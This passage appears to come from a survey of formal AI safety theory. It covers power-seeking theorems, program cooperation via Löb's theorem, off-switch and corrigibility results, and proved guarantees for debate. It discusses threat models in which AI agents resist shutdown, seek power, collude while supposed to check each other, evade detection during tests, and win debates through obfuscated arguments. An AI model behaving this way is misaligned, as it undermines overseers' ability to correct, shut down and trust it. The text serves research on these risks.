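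A proof assistant's kernel would not have caught the mistake, because it only checks a proof against its formal statement, and as far as anyone knows these matched. The error was in the English sentence that people took away from the theorem. If someone had written that sentence in Lean, as "an action that leads to more POWER is optimal more often", they could not have proved it, and the three careers would have been a counterexample. Formalising the interpretation could have exposed the error, but someone would first have had to suspect that it went beyond the theorem.

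### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later came to see reasoning about optimal policies at all as a larger problem. A critic had objected early on that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is so complex that finding it would take unlimited computation, and that a complete list of perfect moves is not the same kind of thing as skill. The critic also doubted that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward would ever develop goals, since it might just get stuck in some mediocre behaviour.

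Turner's answer at the time was that simple models come first and that one can add realism later. We can't predict how a chess champion will open, but we can predict that the champion won't let a beginner win in two moves. In the same way, if staying switched on serves most goals better, a clever but imperfect agent should be able to notice that. This is still the best defence of the theorems, though it assumes that the trained system has a goal and plans how to reach it.

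Turner has since conceded the point. In a May 2023 note on the original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Elsewhere Turner said that not listening to the critic was a serious error, and admitted to fantasising about retracting one or both of the papers. Turner's reason is that a training algorithm uses reward to decide how to adjust the network's weights, which doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have reward as a goal. Turner still thinks the theorems say something interesting about agents that plan to achieve internal goals, but this is a different claim from the one in the papers.

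Lean's kernel could not have detected this either, because it accepts any well-formed definition of an optimal policy, and theorems about optimal policies stay true whether or not any trained network resembles one. Even the definition of POWER assumes optimality, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

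### From perfect agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that favours A can be permuted into one that favours B. If each setting that favours A has n permuted versions that favour B, and all these versions are different, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This is the same swapping argument as in the table, where n was two.

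Some very unintelligent procedures are retargetable. Suppose a program reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice, so the program is retargetable, whereas a program that always picks A is not. Turner and Tadepalli also prove retargetability for a simple learning algorithm that tries several actions, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best.

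As an example of more realistic training, Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, probably can be redirected this way. They conclude that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable and therefore tend to produce agents that keep their options open. This seems plausible, since people want training methods that work for many tasks. But they call the step to advanced real-world agents speculation, and their theorem still counts every permitted setting equally, including settings that no developer would choose.

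Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for the training process in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They start from all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit that behaviour, and can be distinguished only on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

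Suppose the agent is now in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or stay on, and its goal favours shutdown. We can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that did not occur in training and that the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training data just as well, but it favours staying on. With n such states, there are n of these goals for every goal that favours shutdown, which gives the share n/(n + 1).

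The argument assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that training picks this goal at random from all the compatible ones. It also assumes that the agent is far-sighted, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't reach anything it met in training from the new situation. Turner disputed the assumption that training picks the goal at random. A network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to the top right and search harder for cheese once it got there. Hardly any of the compatible goals would produce this behavior, because a compatible goal can assign any rewards to unfamiliar mazes. The network had picked up habits connected with its past rewards, as Turner had predicted.

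Krakovna replied that the theorem was meant to predict only a tendency to seek power, not behaviour in general, and that motives built from past rewards would probably show the same tendency. The theorem doesn't prove this claim about motives, though it may well be true. They also disagreed about method, because Krakovna valued formal claims for making errors easier to spot, while Turner preferred a correct informal claim to a wrong formal one.

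### Power without counting states

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from decision theory instead of reinforcement learning. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. From each point, it can bring about certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and allows all possible preferences except indifference to everything.

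On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and will accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney offers this in reply to the complaint that such results are true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

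This helps with Dreamland because it doesn't require counting states. With some idealisation, an agent that stays on could do nothing and get whatever shutdown would have brought. Adding more sheep to Dreamland makes no difference if an agent that stays on can count them too. The idealisation matters, though, because an agent that has refused an order to shut down can no longer bring about the outcome in which it obeyed. If it cares about obedience, staying on does not offer everything that shutdown does. Tarsney also concedes that real choices almost always close off something.

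Looser definitions can compare more positions, but Tarsney proves that no definition can rank them all and still predict what random agents will choose. One example has three possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

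| | Rule one outcome out | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent happy with any outcome but one | 1 | 4/5 |
| Agent happy with only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The figures are expected utilities. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from not knowing what goals agents have.

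The theory is most predictive when an agent has a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that power would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney expects the theory to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where bids for power are risky and rule out other good options.

### From staying on to taking over

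Thorstad's broadest complaint is that the theorems don't show what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. They show only that agents would keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Most people find money useful for almost everything they want, but few would rob a bank to get it. POWER also differs from power over people, since an agent can have a great deal of it and use it to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense. Tarsney supplies part of the missing step: when agents want different things and will not give way to each other, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's. Tarsney leaves open how often this leads to the disempowerment of humans.

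Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these values are shuffled among the four acts, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the shuffles. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it would not make you any more likely to commit one, because your values did not come from a shuffle. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the same point by objecting that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make.

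The best reply is that a random goal represents our ignorance, and that ignorance about the goals of a very capable system is itself alarming. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws. Thorstad seems to be right on this point. The theorems show what to expect if training leaves the relevant goals to chance, and only evidence about training can show whether it does.

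Thorstad also thinks that capable systems will understand morality too well to go badly wrong. When asked to play a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This is evidence of moral understanding, but much weaker evidence of how a system would act on its own, and Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

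### Lean and experiments

Nobody seems to have published a Lean version of these theorems. Writing one looks feasible, since the central arguments concern finite sets and permutations, and the author would have to state every condition. It would add little to the debate, because Thorstad accepts the proofs. In the Lean file, "shutdown" would be the name of a state whose only exit leads back to itself, and the kernel would accept the same theorem if that state had any other name.

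Experiments bear more directly on the dispute. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that researchers have measured power-seeking in reinforcement learning on gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. Gridworlds come close to meeting the theorems' assumptions, which makes them a fair test of the mathematics, but they are a poor guide to large language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that, among language models playing games, those with extra training to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the prediction, but it also has a simpler explanation. If a game rewards gaining power, training will teach a model to gain it, even if the model does not reason about what power is useful for.

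A direct test would train many agents in the same environment with the rewards shuffled, then count how many avoid shutdown in a situation they have not met before. A single model's response to shutdown would neither confirm nor refute the theorems, since they concern shares of goals and allow exceptions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also warns that penalising visible power-seeking could reward a model for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. A model trained this way might pass a shutdown test only because it had learned to avoid detection.

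## Theorems about cooperation between programs and about accepting shutdown

The power-seeking theorems concern what most goals would lead an agent to do. A theorist can also specify one agent in full and prove how it behaves. This work belongs to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and is the part of alignment research closest to pure mathematics. Many of the proofs are short, and some are already written in Lean. It is harder to establish whether the definitions capture the concepts they are named after and whether any real system satisfies the premises.

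### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2.

The players can also be programs that read each other's source code before they choose. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against any program that differs from it even slightly. If both programs instead simulated their opponents, neither would finish, because each would run the other, which would run the first, and so on.

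In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

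It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the matter. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is then:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.

Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it also proves. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems to be a weak claim, that φ is true if Peano arithmetic proves it.

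The argument uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "□ψ → φ", constructed with the kind of self-reference Gödel used. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "□ψ → φ" has one too, and so does □ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ. Since we assumed □φ → φ, we get □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Therefore □ψ holds, and so does φ.

For the two FairBots, let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

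1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, since a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So the two FairBots cooperate, a result Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. The programs don't have to be copies of each other. They still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages or, within certain limits, use different axioms. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds a FairBot that simulates its opponent. This version avoids an endless regress of simulations by occasionally cooperating without running one, and it cooperates with the proof-based versions.

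FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this proof, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a copy of itself might find a proof of the false statement that the defector cooperates, and so cooperate with the defector. With the axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

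### Bounded proofs, Lean and neural networks

FairBot as defined might search for a proof for ever. A usable version, FairBotₖ, gives up after checking all proofs up to length k. Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches in 2019. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the result is that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate once k is large enough.

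*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes the first Lean 4 formalisation of this theory. It covers nine programs, which make 45 pairings, counting each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. The results in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) are all in Lean. They answer several questions that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022, and refute one of their examples. Such errors are unusually easy to correct because a proof can settle what two short programs do.

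The theorem assumes that each player can read the other's code and find a short enough proof about it. *Math for AI safety* calls the result a proof of concept. Neural networks meet the first condition in a sense, since one player could hand over its weights, but they may not meet the second. If a network with no randomness reads FairBot's code and answers "cooperate", the record of its calculation is a proof that it cooperates, but that proof could run to billions of steps, probably too many for any practical k.

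A worse problem arises when two networks play each other, because line 1 of the derivation requires each to cooperate whenever a proof of the other's cooperation exists. FairBot meets this requirement by a single line of code, but showing that a trained network meets it would require establishing how its weights respond to every possible proof, and nobody knows how to do that for a large model. A network could leave the decision to a short program like FairBot, and the theorem would hold for that program, but somebody would still have to check that the program shown is the one that runs. Cooperation may also be unwelcome, because it amounts to collusion if the two systems are supposed to check each other's work.

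### A utility theorem and the names in its code

Decision theorists more often describe an agent by its preferences than by its code. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in 1944. It concerns lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and it assumes four things about how an agent ranks them:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
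- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence:** mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

The theorem is that such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. One way to construct the function is to assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Suppose Paris is the best holiday and a remote village the worst. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village, then Rome has utility 0.7.

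Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean proof of this theorem as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The theorem alone can't provide that foundation, because it applies equally to an agent that wants to help people and one that wants to harm them. Li therefore adds definitions with more ambitious names.

| Name in the code | What the name suggests | What the code states |
|---|---|---|
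| `deferencePrinciple` | The AI respects clear human preferences | If humans like q at least as much as p, the AI likes p at least as much as q |
| `safetyConstraint` | The AI avoids any risk of catastrophe | For every risky lottery, some lottery is at least as good |
| `datasetCoverage` | The training data cover the range of preferences | The data contain at least one comparison |
| `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` | Learned rewards provably give rational preferences | The same claim, declared as an axiom without proof |

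The first row assumes that humans have consistent preferences. If p is poison and q is medicine, humans prefer medicine to everything they prefer poison to, and the code therefore requires the AI to rank poison at least as high as medicine. Li's commentary states the principle correctly, so the author probably just swapped two letters. `safetyConstraint` excludes nothing, because every lottery is at least as good as itself.

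The axiom is unproved, and it also contradicts the definitions in Li's code. There, a reward model contains a utility function and a preference relation, but the link between them is only a default that a user can override. A user can therefore define a model that ranks medicine above poison and compares nothing else. This model fits a dataset containing only that comparison, so the axiom implies that its preferences are complete, which is false. Lean can prove any statement from this contradiction. Li's commentary calls the axiom an assumption, but the main text claims a proof.

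The continuity axiom, as printed, also undermines the main theorem. It assumes only that p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is better than r, so q may be the same lottery as p. In that case, the axiom implies that some mixture of p and r is better than p, but independence implies that p is better than every such mixture. An agent can therefore satisfy all the printed axioms only if it is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true for that agent but trivial, since every outcome can have utility 0. The agent also meets Li's definition of an aligned AI, even though it is indifferent between giving people medicine and giving them poison.

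None of this affects the classical theorem, whose continuity axiom uses strict preferences throughout, but the formalization is not faithful to it. Li reports checking that ordinary expected-utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this check covers only independence. The same check on the continuity axiom would have failed, exposing the error.

### The off-switch game

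An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out five conditions for this in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, should not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and should not cause the button to be pressed. Any agents it creates must also accept shutdown. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

Turner and colleagues showed that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to avoid shutdown, so a corrigible agent needs some reason to accept it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found one in 2017 with the off-switch game. In this game, an assistant is considering an action. It can disable the switch and act, turn itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action or switch the assistant off.

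Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, being off is worth 0, and the assistant's objective is whatever is best for the human.

| Assistant's move | Expected value if the human always judges correctly | Expected value if the human errs with probability e |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 5 | 5 − 8e |

Waiting is best if the human judges perfectly, because the human then blocks the action whenever it would do harm. It still beats acting if the human errs with probability e below 3/8. But if the assistant becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of a human mistake makes it act.

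The assistant defers here because it is unsure and thinks the human knows better. Only experiments can show whether a trained system has this uncertainty, keeps it as it learns, and aims at the human's good. Andrew Garber and colleagues later studied a version in which each side sees only part of the situation. They found that giving the human more information can make the assistant less willing to defer.

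### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about shutdown. They show, roughly, that agents satisfying some harmless-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed, or to stop it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

As a simplified case of the difficulty, suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down and staying on to earn 100. If it could earn any more by staying on, such as 101, it would have a reason to prevent the button from shutting it down. If it could earn any less, such as 99, it would have a reason to get the button pressed.

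Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. The agent could then have no preference between shutdown and either 100 or 101, although it prefers 101 to 100. Many people have preference gaps like this when they compare two very different careers, because a small rise in one salary doesn't settle the choice. Thornley would train agents to have such gaps between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. Whether training can produce these gaps, and whether they last in unfamiliar situations, are empirical questions.

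### Five ranked components

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly, so that it no longer depends on uncertainty. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five components, with the largest weight on the first:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or for turning itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
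3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message to the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, measured by how far a list of other goals gains or loses compared with doing nothing.
5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that the lower components can't outweigh the higher ones. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1. An assistant that acts instead of waiting loses 800 on deference. In return, it could gain at most 400 from truthfulness, 100 from caution and 20 from the task. Switch access gives it no reason to act, because waiting leaves the switch alone. It will therefore wait even if it is certain that its action is worth 10 and expects the human to refuse.

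Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, minimizes side effects and then does the task as well as possible. This holds even if the human is unreliable or poorly informed. An agent that gets its largest reward for waiting can be expected to wait, so the theorem is less remarkable than it may sound. The game's rules also guarantee that the assistant shuts down if it waits and the human chooses "off", which engineers would have to ensure in a real system.

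A corrigible assistant can still do harm if the human approves bad actions, and Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. To guarantee that the assistant does no net harm, Nayebi adds the premises that the human always chooses "off" when the evidence favours it and that being off is not itself harmful on average. The first premise is a demanding empirical claim about people.

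Nayebi also proves that no single reward signal can secure all five of Soares's conditions in every environment that offers a shutdown action, rewards some catastrophic states, and allows the agent to overwrite its future rewards with a larger constant. Nayebi says the gaps between the weights avoid this result, but the weighted sum is also a single number, and the gaps don't protect it from an action that replaces the whole sum. The positive theorems hold because they treat the sum as fixed.

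### How accurately the components must be learned

Developers would have to train approximations of these components. For a single round Nayebi proves that

probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where failure means acting without approval, turning itself off, lying or causing avoidable side effects. Planning error is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and model error is how far the learned utility differs from the intended one. C depends on the gaps between the weights, and in the example it can be as low as about 0.02.

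The abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, which developers could estimate by testing, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. An error of 100 in one history out of a million adds only 0.01 to the mean-squared error, but it makes the worst-case error at least 100.

If the learned component for truthfulness scores a single lie as true, it is off by 2, and the weight of 200 multiplies that error to 400. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 31 on the probability of failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The premise therefore requires a lie detector that is never badly wrong. Experiments can estimate how often a detector fails on tested cases, but not how badly it fails in the worst case. An agent that maximises the learned score also has an incentive to find histories where the score is too high.

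The theorem for many rounds is weaker still. It covers agents that create other agents, provided these inherit the same five components. It also requires three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to exceed

ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount rate and M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margins can exceed ε₀ only if the second, third and fourth weights are each above ε₀ and the first is above 2ε₀. M is then greater than 5ε₀, which equals 10Mγ/(1 − γ), and this is possible only if γ is below 1/11. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that value a reward in the next round at less than one eleventh of the same reward now. Reinforcement learning commonly uses discount rates of about 0.99.

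For agents that short-sighted, the bound on failure grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. After ten rounds, the bound is over 2.5 billion times the error. Nayebi also tracks a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as humans lose control. Even if none of the listed failures occurs, the theorem shows only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96 per cent.

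In the 2025 paper, Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests how to measure each component in current language models, for example measuring truthfulness by checking facts against retrieved documents. In the February 2026 workshop version, he instead calls it a complete formal solution and adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The later description is fairer, but because of the condition on γ, measuring the components better would not be enough to implement the framework.

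### No general test for corrigibility

An attacker might overwrite the five components, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could then test whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. No algorithm can do this for every agent. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P runs, and violates corrigibility if P stops. A test that worked for every agent would therefore also determine whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

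This rules out a test that works for every agent and environment over unlimited time, but a proof about one particular agent may still be possible, and its designers can make that proof easier by keeping the design simple. Nayebi lists three ways to work within this limit: restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response.

The exception is a finite horizon, where the tester asks only about the next H steps. Nayebi states that a fast randomised algorithm can then decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, without revealing the agent's weights. Taken literally, this seems too strong. Suppose the environment sets the variables of a 3-SAT problem at random, and the agent misbehaves only if they satisfy all the conditions. The probability of misbehaviour is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution, so Nayebi's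 algorithm could quickly decide whether any given 3-SAT problem has a solution. Most complexity theorists believe that no fast randomised algorithm can do this.

Repeated simulation can support the weaker claim that violations within H steps are rare, much as random testing can for banned strings. Even this holds only if the simulated environment resembles the one where people will use the agent and the agent doesn't behave differently when it detects a simulation.

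## Proved guarantees for debate as a way of overseeing AI

No algorithm can test every agent for corrigibility, so people have to judge what a system does case by case. This gets harder as the work becomes too complex for them to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to help. Both systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judges which gave the most true, useful information. Developers train both systems to win, which rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

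Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this point, without comparing every destination. Debate leads to good answers if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question when the judges are people, but they can prove a theorem when the judge is an algorithm.

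### Settling a formula by checking one entry

Take a formula with three variables, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true):

there is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. They go through it from left to right, with Alice choosing the value for each "there is" and Bob choosing the value for each "for every". The table shows when the last part of the formula holds.

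| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | false | false |
| x = 0, y = 1 | true | false |
| x = 1, y = 0 | false | true |
| x = 1, y = 1 | true | false |

If Alice chooses x = 1, Bob's choice of y picks one of the bottom two rows. Each contains a "true", so Alice can then choose a z that makes the formula true. Suppose Bob picks y = 0 and Alice picks z = 1. The judge checks that "1 or 0" is true and that 0 differs from 1, and declares Alice the winner without looking at the other seven entries. If z came before y in the formula, Alice would have to choose z first, and Bob could win by setting y equal to z. That verdict would also be correct, because the reordered formula is false.

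The single entry is good evidence only because both sides played as well as possible. Five of the eight entries are false, so a judge who looked at a random one would probably reach the wrong conclusion. If Alice had begun with x = 0, Bob would have set y = 0 and won even though the formula is true.

With a hundred variables the table would have about 10³⁰ entries, and the judge would still check only one. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and the number of turns and the judge's time are also polynomial. A judge who only checks one system's evidence can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

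Optimal play can, however, require a huge amount of computation. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are below 8 and how many are not, perhaps four and three. Bob challenges the three, so she splits that range too. After four splits, she is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily refute. But Bob has to know at every split which half contains the lie. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the best prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

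Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The task was easy in one respect, because the agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

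In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments from around 2020 in which people debated physics questions before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. New rules dealt with these tricks. One, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know what has been said since it was saved. But Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few errors that neither debater can locate.

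One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Splitting the ranges further produces more claims, nearly all of them true. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

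In this example a judge might notice that one argument depends on a much harder problem than the other. Barnes and Christiano could find no such sign for the physics questions. They also describe how a debater can defend a wrong answer. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim and repeats the process. This soon produces plausible false claims to build on, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false. If one step in a thousand is wrong and nobody knows which, checking one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error.

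The 2018 theorem is still true. It explicitly assumed unlimited computing power, and Irving and others had already warned that optimal play might be infeasible. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that able debaters could manage without it by knowing which parts of a huge argument to unpack for the judge. The experiments showed that people debating in ordinary language could often prevent this. The evidence is a set of worked examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, so we can't infer from it how often the tactic would succeed. It still changed the researchers' minds, and they now think that debaters with limited computing power can be trusted only on questions whose whole argument they could write out and have checked. That excludes much of what experts know from experience and can't explain step by step to a layperson.

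### Debates that an honest system can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) accepts this restriction and proves what debate can do under it. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any short question in one step. It assumes the debaters have learned to predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. The task is to carry out a plan of T steps, some of which consult the oracle. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where one step is to leave out studies with clear flaws.

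In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can carry out the steps himself and find Alice's first mistake, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

The main theorem allows for people who disagree. At each step that calls for judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters toss a coin with that bias to decide how the plan continues. Bob can stop the debate at any step. If Alice has said there is a 3/4 chance that people would call a study flawed, the judge then puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree. The guarantee has two parts:

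- **Completeness:** if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to say yes with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a yes to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest debater's is limited. In the table, l is the length of a question to the oracle, and all resource requirements omit constant factors.

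| | People always agree | People may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | T log T | K² T log T |
| Judge's time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements | constant | K² |
| Honest side wins | always | at least 3 times in 5 |

K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than Kδ. A plan that takes a majority vote among many near-certain answers has a small K. If all T steps have to be right, K can be about T, and K² judgements would then be more than the T needed to check every step once. The judge saves effort only if K is much smaller than √T.

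Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable, and about 130 repetitions raise a success rate of 3/5 to above 99 per cent. Each repetition could still require many human judgements, even though the number is constant. Under the published formula, the judge samples human opinion about 20 million times to settle one disputed step, even with K = 1, if the logarithm is natural. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary.

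"The right answer" here means whatever the plan would conclude if people answered every question in it, so the theorem can't correct a bad plan or a widely shared mistake.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The objection about ability applies only partly to the 2023 theorem, because an honest debater can beat a far stronger opponent as long as it can do its own share of the work. The objection about truthfulness is more serious because, once training is over, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, and a dishonest Bob may have no reason to. The alternative is a proof system with a single AI. Classical theorems about such systems can fail when a computation consults a black box such as human judgement, but *How to Avoid Debate* constructs single-AI protocols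 for some of these computations.

### What the Lean proof covers

Irving formalized the main 2023 theorem in Lean 4. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls it "a fairly simple theorem" and "just a baby step", and says the main purpose was to learn the software. In the code, which is close to the description above, Alice names a probability and Bob accepts it or objects. If he accepts, the program tosses a coin and moves on, and if he objects, a verifier called Vera decides the debate.

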